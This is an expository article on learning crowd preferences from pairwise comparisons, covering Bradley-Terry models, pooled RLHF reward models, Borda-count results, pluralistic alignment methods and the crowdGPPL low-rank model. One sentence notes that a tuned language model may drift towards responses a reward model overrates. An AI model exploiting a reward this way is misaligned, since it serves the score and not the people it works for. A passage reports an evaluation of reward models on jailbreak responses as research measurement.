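# Learning a crowd's consensus and each person's own preferences with low-rank models, and whose preferences the result reflects

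## Comparisons, utilities and disagreement in a crowd

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that infers how much people value a set of items from the choices they make among them. The items may be films, arguments, search results or a chatbot's answers. In most applications, many people judge the same items and disagree, and each person makes only a few judgements. A low-rank preference model handles this by splitting each person's preferences into a consensus shared by the crowd and a small number of directions along which people differ, with a few weights per person. Recommender systems use such models to predict choices. The social network X uses one to decide which of its users' fact-checking notes to publish, and researchers have proposed others for language models, which developers usually train on a single score for everybody. It therefore matters how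 well these models separate shared preferences from individual ones, and whose preferences the consensus reflects.

The central quantity is *utility*, a number for how much a person values an item. Nobody observes utility directly, so the models infer it from *pairwise comparisons*, which record which of two items a person preferred.

### Why comparisons and not scores

Numerical ratings are hard to compare because people use numbers differently. Simpson's *Aggregating Weak Annotations from Crowds* gives the example of two raters, Bob and Alice, where Bob's four stars mean the same as Alice's five. One person's use of the scale also drifts over time, and a five-point scale forces ties between items that the rater could tell apart. Asking Bob and Alice which of two items they prefer removes the need to reconcile their scales. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and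 Gurevych, 2019) adds that comparisons can be quicker to give and more accurate.

Comparisons have drawbacks. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) concede in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* that a grade on a five-point scale may hold more information than a single either-or answer, although annotators make more errors when they grade so finely. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so no one judges them all. A person's preference for item a over item b also doesn't show whether they think either is good.

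### From utilities to probabilities

People also contradict themselves, choosing a today and b tomorrow. A *random utility model* allows for this by making the choice probabilistic, so that the further a's utility is above b's, the more likely the person is to pick a. The idea goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which extended a law about judgements of physical stimuli to matters such as opinions on disputed public issues.

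In the Thurstone-Mosteller form, a person's impression of an item at the moment of choice is its utility f plus a random error from a normal distribution with variance σ². The person picks a when f_a plus its error is at least f_b plus its error. The difference between two such independent errors is itself normal, with variance 2σ², so

P(a over b) = Φ((f_a − f_b) / √(2σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Statisticians call this the probit form. Simpson and Gurevych set σ² to 0.5, which turns the denominator into 1 and leaves Φ(f_a − f_b). Chen and colleagues give each item a variance of 1 and therefore divide by √2. The two versions differ only in the unit of utility.

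The Bradley-Terry form replaces Φ with the logistic function:

P(a over b) = logistic(f_a − f_b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f_a − f_b)).

Suppose a has utility 1.5 and b has 0.5. The difference is 1, so the Bradley-Terry probability that the person picks a is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The probit form gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The gap again reflects a difference of unit, since a logistic difference of about 1.7 also gives about 84%. Chen and colleagues report that the two forms perform similarly, and they chose Bradley-Terry because Φ takes more computation. Simpson and Gurevych chose the probit form because it combines exactly with normally distributed uncertainty about the utilities.

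Paired comparison has long been used outside machine learning. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition among its main uses, and McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveys a parallel theory developed by economists. Public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena, also fit variants of Bradley-Terry, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Using the formula does not require assuming that choices come from noisy impressions. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects other motivations for it, including a proof that it is the simplest model, by an explicit measure, that meets certain plausible constraints.

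When the data come from a crowd, it is still unclear what the probability describes. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law applies ideally to a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. In crowd data, hundreds of people each judge a given pair at most once. A fitted probability of 73% may then mean that each person would choose a 73% of the time, or that 73% of people would always choose a and the rest would always choose b. The answers on that pair look the same in both cases. Distinguishing these cases requires several comparisons from each person and a model with terms for individual people.

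### What comparisons leave undetermined

Both formulas contain utilities only as a difference. Adding a constant c to all of Alice's utilities changes no prediction about her, because (f_a + c) − (f_b + c) = f_a − f_b. If her utilities for two films are 1.5 and 0.5 and Bob's are 101.5 and 100.5, the model predicts the same behaviour for both of them. So no number of comparisons can show that Bob enjoys films more than Alice does. Statisticians say that the level of a person's utilities is not *identifiable*, meaning that different levels give the same predictions. Chen and colleagues handle this for their shared scores in the usual way, by requiring the scores to sum to zero. This rule selects one of the equivalent sets of scores but adds no information about anyone.

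The size of the differences between a person's utilities should also be interpreted carefully. With σ² held constant, large differences mean that the person chooses consistently, which may be because they feel strongly or only because they paid close attention to the task.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use the same arithmetic in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The developer then trains a *reward model* to score responses so that the annotators' choices become probable under Bradley-Terry. The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that yields a single number. For each comparison, training reduces −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected), where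 r is the score. This loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point above the other and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Next, the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, fits the language model to the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it works because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels between the two responses, as Alice's constant did.

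### Tools for sparse data

A table of utilities with a row for each of 1,000 people and a column for each of 500 films has 500,000 unknown numbers, far more than the data can support. *Matrix factorisation* assumes that each film has a position on a few components, that each person has a weight on the same components, and that each cell is the sum of position times weight over the components. If one component tracks violence, a film at 0.8 and a viewer with weight −1.5 contribute −1.2 to their cell. Three components need only 4,500 numbers, and a person's answers about some films now help predict their preferences among the rest, through other people who answered similarly. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2013) showed in *Inferring Users’ Preferences from Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons* that the number of comparisons needed to recover one person's ranking of m items grows on average as r log m,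 where r is the *rank*, the number of components. Sorting m items without help from other people takes on the order of m log m comparisons. The reduction depends on the table having low rank, and comparisons reveal only which of two cells in a person's row is larger, never the value of a cell.

A *prior*, or the closely related *penalty*, keeps estimates sensible when there are few answers. Suppose Alice has compared a with b three times and chosen a each time. The utility difference that makes her answers most probable is infinite, because any increase in the difference makes three wins out of three more likely. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 expresses the belief that the difference is probably near zero. With this prior, the best estimate under Bradley-Terry is 0.88, and the predicted chance that she picks a next time is 71%. After thirty wins out of thirty, the estimate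 rises to 2.43 and the chance to 92%. This pull towards zero, or towards a group's value, is called *shrinkage*, and it weakens as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues get a similar effect by adding an imaginary item that beats every real item once and loses to it once. They need something like this because their scores have no finite best fit when all the comparisons between two groups of items went the same way. Shrinkage also makes a person who has answered only three questions look much like the average, even if their preferences are unusual.

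A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions. Here the function takes a description of an item, such as the numerical features of a text, and returns the item's utility. The modeller chooses a kernel, a formula that sets how strongly the utilities of two items should correlate based on how similar their descriptions are. The process then treats the utilities of any set of items as jointly normal with those correlations. If the utilities of two arguments correlate at 0.9, with prior mean 0 and equal variance, then learning that the first has utility 1 moves the expected utility of the second from 0 to 0.9. The predicted utility of an argument unlike any in the data stays near the prior mean, with wide uncertainty. The model can therefore predict preferences for items that nobody has compared yet, but without approximations its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points.

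### Why two people answer differently

Simpson lists four sources of disagreement among annotators: mistakes, spammers, ambiguity and subjectivity. The older methods for crowds treat everything on that list as error. CrowdBT, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced, fits one set of scores for the whole crowd and gives annotator k a quality η_k, the probability that k agrees with the true preference. The probability that k picks a over b is then

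η_k · logistic(f_a − f_b) + (1 − η_k) · logistic(f_b − f_a).

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so that annotator's answers don't affect the ranking. At η = 0 each answer counts as a preference for the other item.

This is sensible for a task with a right answer. Chen and colleagues asked 624 annotators which of two passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons among 491 documents that already had reading levels from 1 to 12. CrowdBT put 69.8% of document pairs in the correct order, against 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. This was a modest gain on a task that most annotators already did well.

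Even with this model, the comparisons alone can't determine whether a ranking or its reverse is correct, because reversing all the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η gives the same probabilities. In a simulation whose annotators were right only a third of the time on average, CrowdBT initially assumed that everyone was reliable and ordered just 10.9% of pairs correctly, so its ranking was nearly reversed. When the initial estimates of annotator quality came from five pairs with known answers, it ordered 89.7% correctly.

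Matters of taste have no such pairs. Suppose 80 people like rich food and 20 like plain food, and all answer carefully. CrowdBT's best fit would give the 20 a quality near zero, reverse their answers, and count the reversed answers as further evidence for rich food. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) makes the related criticism that CrowdBT by construction cannot detect biased workers or extract any information from their answers. The biases it considers include the effect of an item's position on the screen, but CrowdBT's formula fits a steady preference for plain food no better.

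Some recent models still treat disagreement as error. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give each item one reward r for the whole crowd and each worker a competence β between −1 and 1, and model the probability that a worker chooses item a over item b as logistic(β(r_a − r_b)). A worker at 0 answers at random, and one at −1 counts as adversarial. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every reward while halving every β, so they centre the rewards and fix their overall spread. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that models of this type give less weight to annotators they estimate to be unreliable and more to consistent ones. Consistency here means agreement with the shared ranking, so on a question of taste the extra weight goes to people who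 already agree with the crowd.

At the other extreme, one can fit a separate model to each person. Differences between people's answers then count as differences in preference, and only a person's inconsistency with themselves counts as noise. No one's answers are overruled by anyone else's. But nothing learned about Alice helps estimate Bob's utilities, which makes the approach hard to use when Bob has answered ten questions about a thousand items. It also yields no consensus unless someone combines the separate utilities afterwards. To do that, they must first decide how to align the levels of different people's utilities, which the comparisons don't determine.

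Simpson and Gurevych compromise by modelling each person's utility as a shared utility plus a deviation built from a few common components. In this model, two people differ mostly in how much weight they give the same things, such as whether a book is science fiction. Ten answers from Bob can then reveal a lot about his preferences, provided that his tastes resemble some mixture of other people's. If he has a quirk that nobody else in the data shares, the model will probably treat it as noise.

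The standard reward model for a language model does none of this. Liu and colleagues point out that its Bradley-Terry equation assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so a disagreement between two annotators affects the fit exactly as if one annotator had changed her mind.

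## What a single pooled reward encodes

When people disagree, no single utility can match all of their choices. A developer who fits one without terms for individual users gets a *pooled reward*, which combines everyone's preferences by some rule. The developer rarely picks that rule on purpose, because it follows from the Bradley-Terry loss and the pairs that annotators happened to see.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the model. The annotator's identity matters most here, but passing moods, errors of judgement and differences in the annotators' instructions also count. All of them affect the training data in the same way. From any number of comparisons between items a and b, a model without user terms can learn only p(a, b), the share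 that a wins.

### The Borda theorem

In the Borda count, an old voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. An item's Borda score, averaged over voters, is the sum of the shares of voters who prefer it to each of the other items. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry learning over hidden context ranks items in the same order as their Borda scores.

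The theorem assumes a finite set of items, pairs drawn uniformly at random, an unlimited number of comparisons, and a fitted utility that can take any value for any item. Adding a penalty on the squared utilities doesn't change the result. A real reward model has less freedom, since it must compute its scores from text.

The proof starts from the best fit, where the slope of the loss with respect to each item's utility is zero. Without a penalty, this gives for every item a

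Σ logistic(f_a − f_c) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other items c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a if a meets each rival once, and the right side is a's Borda score. Now add ½ to both sides, as if a had also met itself. The left side then becomes the same increasing function of f_a for every item, so a higher Borda score requires a higher fitted utility, and the reverse. A penalty adds a multiple of f_a to the left side, which is still increasing.

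Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B among 60% of people and C among 60%, which gives it a score of 1.2. B beats A among 40% and C among everyone, for a score of 1.4. C beats only A, among 40%, and scores 0.4. The pooled reward therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. With A's utility set to 0, the best fit gives B 0.31 and C −1.24. It reproduces each item's total number of wins but none of the individual pairs:

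| Pair | People who prefer the first response | Pooled reward's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

If the developer leaves C out, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Including C helped B more than A because everyone preferred B to C, while only 60% of people preferred A to C. The winner therefore depends on which alternatives the annotators saw.

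The order also depends on how often people saw each response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to direct preference optimisation and to uneven sampling, where each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears. If A and B are equally common in the example above, A comes first when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and B comes first when C makes up more. In the paper's own example, with two equally common types of user, raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more data doesn't remove this effect, which occurs even with unlimited comparisons.

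Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win.

### Strength of preference

A Borda score counts how many rivals a person ranks below an item, but doesn't measure how strongly the person prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to averaging each item's percentile within each person's own utilities. They illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant lose so much that keeping the information would have produced higher average utility. The same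 paper acknowledges that ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage, because a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A pooled reward doesn't always follow the majority. In another of their examples, 60% of people value item a at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value item b at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everybody values item c at 2. Item a has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the Borda count puts b first.

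Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover average utility from the same comparisons. Their proof uses only two items. Item a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, item b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. If people always choose the item they value more, half of them choose b in both populations. The data are identical, but b has the higher average in the first population and a does in the second.

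Shirali and colleagues likewise find that nobody can learn the average reward across types of user from anonymous data, even when each type follows a Bradley-Terry model. They still defend the average as the right target for a system that must treat everyone alike, because comparisons don't determine the level of each person's utilities. Adding a constant to all of Alice's utilities raises every item's average utility equally, so the ranking stays the same. The same constant can change which item is best for the worst-off person, so comparisons don't determine which item a rule that maximises the minimum would choose. Under mild technical conditions, they prove that only weighted sums of people's rewards, plus a constant, avoid this problem. Unequal weights would need a justification, which leaves the plain average.

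Shirali and colleagues also compared the two rules on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They used a standard choice model to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. With all four answers sampled equally, Borda ranked the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite. Average utility was highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in the sampling changed Borda's winner. The researchers selected this question themselves, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. Survey answers about one's own next car also differ from judgements of a chatbot's responses.

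### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify the loss with a method's *distortion*, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of the highest achievable average utility.

Under the model's assumptions, every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks x over y with probability logistic(β(u_x − u_y)). The number β is the same for everyone and sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If people choose the worst possible item over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.60.

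When each person gives one comparison and there are many items, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.34 at that value of β. The population behind this bound has a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. For instance, let 19% of people value item a at 1 and everything else at 0, while 81% value a at 0 and every other item at 0.1. The minority chooses a almost every time, but the majority is so much larger that its mild dislike balances the count. Every pair in the pooled data then splits about 50–50. Item a has an average utility of 0.19 and every other item 0.08, and nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest.

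Standard training does worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that, without the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, the Borda rule's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 5.5 at β = 4.60, and grows at least in proportion to β when β is large. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in β. In the example used to prove this, a response c appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the tuned model can hardly ever produce it. The reward is then accurate about c but can misrank the responses the model does produce. If the two responses in a comparison are also not sampled independently of each other, the distortion has no upper limit at any β.

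An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has a worst case of 2.34 with or without the penalty, which is the best the bound allows. It drops the single reward and looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the penalty permits. In the A, B, C example, with no penalty, it would choose A whether or not C was available.

These figures describe worst cases, and the exponential figure requires comparisons that differ greatly from what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the comparisons match the starting model's output. The framework also assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone and that people who choose more consistently care more, although they may only be paying closer attention.

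### What anonymous comparisons can still reveal

When 60% of comparisons between responses A and B favour A, the crowd may be split 60–40, or everyone may share a weak preference for A, with a utility difference of 0.41. One comparison from each person can't distinguish the two cases, and the pooled reward is the same in both. A is the better response for everyone if they share the weak preference, but the wrong one for 40% of people if the crowd is split. A system that could identify those people should give them B.

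Data on more items can reveal that the pooled reward is missing something. In the A, B, C example, it misses the true share by 18 percentage points on every pair, so a careful developer would notice the misfit. The same shares would also arise if each person ranked the items A, B, C on 60% of occasions and B, C, A on the rest. The misfit is therefore evidence of hidden context, but it doesn't show that the context is which annotator made the comparison.

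Even when we know that people's preferences differ, the share who prefer each option in a pair may not determine how they differ. Suppose half of one crowd ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, while half of another ranks B, A, C and half ranks C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both crowds. But if each person picks a favourite from all three, nobody in the first crowd picks B and nobody in the second picks A. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove more generally that one two-way comparison per person doesn't identify the distribution of preferences in a population, however many people take part, but one choice among three does. Their proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response.

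Linking each person's answers also helps, even without knowing who the person is. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction towards the average reward that needs only a second comparison from the same annotator for each comparison in the data. An exact correction is harder. Given labels from every type of user on every pair, they construct a direct preference optimisation loss that reaches the correct answer in the limit, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such loss can use the other pairs, and conclude that a developer who wants to use all the data must train individual reward models.

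Researchers have proposed several methods for data in which nothing links one answer to another. The earliest described here is *distributional preference learning*, by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)). A large s indicates that a response's value depends on something that isn't in the model's input.

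They tested the idea in 2023 on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, using comparisons that annotators had labeled half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The prompts revealed which purpose applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite purpose. They then measured the share of variation in utility that the responses explained. It was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden context.

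The same experiment tested whether the extra information was useful, using 187 pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary pooled reward scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. Another version of the distributional model, which spreads probability over ten fixed scores, did so in 32.1% of pairs when the team ranked responses by their mean scores. When the team ranked them by the bottom 1% of each distribution instead, the figure fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the pooled reward. The team only scored existing responses and didn't train a chatbot on these rewards. The hidden context was also a labelling instruction rather than a difference between people. Finally, the method treats the scores of two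 responses as independent, so it can't represent a tendency for people who like one response to dislike another.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps several complete reward functions, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that response. Two functions with weights 0.6 and 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated for the A, B, C crowd. A developer can then tune one language model to each function and show users a range of answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

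The number of functions needed for a mean squared error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of annotators. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with exactly known shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore build an approximate set step by step, training each new reward model on the remaining error. They report lower calibration error than the best possible single reward. That baseline is easy to beat because, if the higher-scoring response is always counted as preferred, a single reward can only predict 0% or 100% for each pair, which gives a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 split.

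They do not claim to recover the real groups in the population, since infinitely many mixtures fit the same shares. They also show how to remove "outlier" functions, which disagree with the population far more often than the best single function does, with a limited loss of calibration. This can remove a small group whose preferences are coherent. For example, if 95% of people rank A, B, C and 5% rank B, C, A, the majority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen person on 3% of pairs and the minority's on 63%.

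*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which looks for shared directions of disagreement, using simulated vehicles and robots. The model turns each recording of a robot's behaviour into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected recording's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers well.

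In the experiments, each user cared about one objective, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. On a task where a robot arm reaches for one of four goals, the anonymous method predicted 93.5% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 54.7% for a pooled reward. On a simulated humanoid, the gain was small, 77.9% compared with 76.3%. In a kitchen with four possible tasks, the anonymous method reached 72.2%, compared with 55.3% for the pooled reward and 78.4% for a version that was given the annotator's identity for each training answer.

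The anonymous version was only modestly less accurate on comparisons, but robots trained on its rewards did their users' preferred task far less often. In Kalra and colleagues' four-task kitchen, robots completed that task 66% of the time when the rewards were learned with identities and 5% when they were learned without them. With only two tasks, the rates were 83% and 33%. The anonymous method also has to link each new user's answers at the end, because it uses them to estimate that user's weights. These users' preferences were much simpler than most people's opinions about text.

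### When pooling is the better choice

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved a result in favour of pooling. Each person's utility for an item is the population's average plus a deviation. Suppose the deviations are independent across items and have the same distribution for every item, and that this distribution meets a mild condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. A pooled reward then ranks the items by average utility. The Borda count ranks the items in the same order as the average because the deviations give no item a systematic advantage.

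Pooling then makes good use of scarce data. If 500 people each judge the same evenly matched pair once, the standard error of its win rate is about 2.2 percentage points. Each person's single answer, though, is very weak evidence of that person's own preferences. The reading-difficulty task on which CrowdBT barely improved on plain Bradley-Terry is probably close to this situation.

There are also reasons to want a single reward even when people differ. A system may have no information about which type of user it is serving. Shirali and colleagues add that a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety may sometimes matter more than individual preference, and Halpern and colleagues accept that annotators may share a standard on safety. These reasons don't by themselves justify using the Borda count to arrive at that reward.

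The theorem's condition allows deviations to come from lasting tastes as well as momentary slips, provided that a person's taste for one item does not predict their taste for another. The pooled ranking is then correct for the population's average but can still be wrong for many individuals. The guarantee no longer holds when deviations follow shared patterns, as when people who dislike one violent film dislike most of them. A low-rank model is designed to estimate those patterns, which requires a record of which answers came from the same person.

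## A consensus utility plus a few shared directions of disagreement

Simpson and Gurevych call their low-rank model crowdGPPL. The last four letters stand for Gaussian process preference learning, an older method that fits a utility function to one person's comparisons. CrowdGPPL extends it to a crowd by giving user j this utility for item a:

f(a, j) = t(a) + Σ v_c(a) · w_c(j),

where the sum runs over C components. The consensus utility t(a) is the same for every user. The item factors v_c(a) and user weights w_c(j) are the positions and weights of matrix factorisation, and the whole sum is user j's individual deviation from the consensus.

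A component for science fiction, for instance, would rank the novels. A reader with a large positive weight on it shares that ranking, and a reader with a negative weight reverses it. Each reader has a weight on every component, which makes the model more flexible than one that sorts people into groups. Two people may like the same genre of music and disagree about all the others. A group model must put them either together or apart, but a component model can use each person's answers to learn about the other only for the genre they both like.

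With N items and U users, the utilities form a table F with N rows and U columns:

F = VᵀW + t1ᵀ.

V has a row for each component and a column for each item, W has a row for each component and a column for each user, and 1 is a column of U ones. The product VᵀW has rank at most C, and t1ᵀ repeats the consensus column t once for each user. The consensus therefore works like an extra component with a weight of 1 for every user.

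The consensus adds only N numbers to the C × (N + U) needed for the components. With 1,000 users, 500 films and three components, the total rises from 4,500 to 5,000. If each user makes ten comparisons, there are two comparisons for every number to be estimated. Estimating a separate utility for every user and film would leave one comparison for every fifty numbers.

The model turns utilities into choices with the probit form, so the probability that user j picks a over b is Φ(z), where

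z = t(a) − t(b) + Σ (v_c(a) − v_c(b)) · w_c(j).

A user's weight on a component affects the prediction only if the two items differ on that component.

### Three items and one component

Suppose three items have consensus utilities of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7, and positions of 1, −1 and 0 on a single component. Alice has a weight of 0.8, so her utilities are 1.3, −0.6 and −0.7. Bob has a weight of −0.9, so his are −0.4, 1.1 and −0.7. The table gives the predicted choices for Alice, Bob, someone with a weight of exactly zero, and a new user whose weight is unknown except that weights have mean 0 and variance 1.

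| Choice | Alice | Bob | Weight of zero | New user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 over item 2 | 97% | 7% | 62% | 55% |
| Item 1 over item 3 | 98% | 62% | 88% | 80% |
| Item 2 over item 3 | 54% | 96% | 82% | 74% |

The new user's utility difference between items 1 and 2 is 0.3 + 2w, which has mean 0.3 and variance 4. Averaging Φ over that uncertainty gives

Φ(0.3 / √(1 + 4)) = Φ(0.13) ≈ 0.55.

The 1 under the root comes from the randomness of a single choice, and the 4 comes from not knowing the person. The model predicts the consensus ranking for both the new user and someone with a weight of zero, but its predictions for the new user are less certain because she may turn out to be like Alice or like Bob.

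The same calculation shows how the consensus differs from a pooled reward. In a large crowd whose weights have mean 0 and variance 1, item 1 wins 55% of its comparisons with item 2. A pooled model, which has no user terms, would predict 55% if fitted to that pair. The consensus utilities give 62%, which is the probability that a person with weight 0 on the component chooses item 1, not a share of the crowd's choices.

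A pooled fit and the consensus can disagree about which item is better. Suppose that only people like Bob ever compare items 1 and 2. Item 1 loses 93% of the time, so a pooled fit to the pair puts it 1.5 below item 2. CrowdGPPL may already have learned from other comparisons that these people have weights of −0.9 and that item 1 lies 2 above item 2 on the component. It then attributes −1.8 of the difference to their taste, which leaves item 1 ahead by 0.3 in the consensus. Simpson and Gurevych give this as a reason to model individuals even when only the consensus matters, since a small and unusual group may supply most of the answers about some items. The correction depends on how accurate the estimated weights and positions are, and on how the level of t is set, which the comparisons may not determine.

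We can also learn from one answer about items it didn't involve. If t and v are already known and the new user picks item 2 over item 1, the expected value of her weight moves from 0 to −0.79. The predicted chance that she would pick item 2 over item 1 again rises from 45% to 77%. The predicted chance that she prefers item 2 to item 3 rises from 74% to 92%, although she has never seen item 3.

### Priors on the consensus, the components and the weights

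In practice the model must learn t, v and w together from sparse answers. CrowdGPPL gives each of them a Gaussian process prior with mean zero:

- t ~ GP(0, k_θ / s_t)
- v_c ~ GP(0, k_θ / s_v,c)
- w_c ~ GP(0, k_η / s_w,c)

The kernel k_θ compares the features of two items, and k_η compares the features of two users, such as their age or region. Similar items therefore tend to have similar consensus utilities and positions, and similar users tend to have similar weights.

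Simpson and Gurevych used the Matérn 3/2 kernel in their simulations. For a single feature, it gives two items a correlation of (1 + √3·r) · e^(−√3·r), where r is the distance between them divided by a *length-scale*. The correlation is 0.48 at a distance of one length-scale and 0.03 at three. They set the length-scales with a rule based on median distances, which takes much less computation than searching for the best values.

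Because a user's weights depend only on their features, two users with identical features get identical weights, whatever each of them chose. If the only features were age band and region, the model would estimate each demographic group's tastes and assign them to everyone in the group. The model can treat Alice and Bob as individuals only if the features distinguish them, or if the modeller drops the features and makes every user's weights independent in the prior.

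Each s is an inverse scale, so 1/s is the prior variance. If 1/s is 1 for both a component's item factors and its user weights, the component adds a variance of 1 to people's utilities. If both values are 0.1, it adds a variance of only 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1, and hardly changes any prediction. The model gives each s a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers, and learns it from the data. According to Simpson and Gurevych, the scales and values of components not needed to fit the data shrink towards zero, so the modeller can choose a large C without tuning it. They used 20 components in simulations where the data came from as few as one.

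### Fitting the model

CrowdGPPL uses a series of approximations to estimate the *posterior*, the distribution of the unknown quantities given the answers. The posterior has no exact formula because the utilities are no longer normally distributed once an answer is observed, even with the probit form, and because the deviations are products of two unknowns, v and w. The approximations also avoid the cubic computing time of Gaussian processes.

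The method first treats an answer y, recorded as 1 or 0, as a measurement of Φ(z) with normally distributed error. A yes-or-no answer with probability p has variance p(1 − p), but p is unknown. The method therefore represents the prior belief about p with a beta distribution, updates it on the observed answer, and uses the resulting variance for the error. For example, if z has a standard normal prior, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. After the user picks a, the expected value of p is 2/3 and the variance is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22.

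The measurement is still a curved function of the utilities, so the method replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate ẑ:

Φ(z) ≈ Φ(ẑ) + φ(ẑ) · (z − ẑ),

where φ is the standard normal density. At ẑ = 0.3, the tangent gives 0.694 for z = 0.5, close to the true value of 0.691. For z = 2 it gives 1.27, which is impossible for a probability. The algorithm therefore has to recompute the tangent as the estimates move, alternating between the tangent and the utilities. With normal errors and a straight line, the posterior for a single utility function is normal again, and updating it amounts to ordinary regression.

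*Inducing points* reduce the computation and storage required. These are M representative items and M representative users, where M is much smaller than the number in the data. Simpson and Gurevych group the feature vectors into M clusters and use the cluster centres. The algorithm keeps distributions for t, v and w only at these points and uses the kernel to infer their values for all other items and users. With 100 inducing items, 100 inducing users and three components, the model stores four distributions over items and three over users. Each has 100 means and a 100 × 100 table of covariances, for a total of about 71,000 numbers. Fitting a separate Gaussian process to each of 1,000 users, with 100 inducing points each, would require storing about 10 million numbers.

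To handle the products, the method assumes that the posterior *factorises*, meaning that t, each v_c, each w_c and each s are independent of one another given the data. The algorithm can then update them one at a time. With the distribution of the user weights held fixed, estimating a component's item factors is again a regression, in which an answer counts for more if the user's weight is large and for almost nothing if the weight is known to be near zero. The algorithm then holds the item factors fixed and estimates the weights in the same way.

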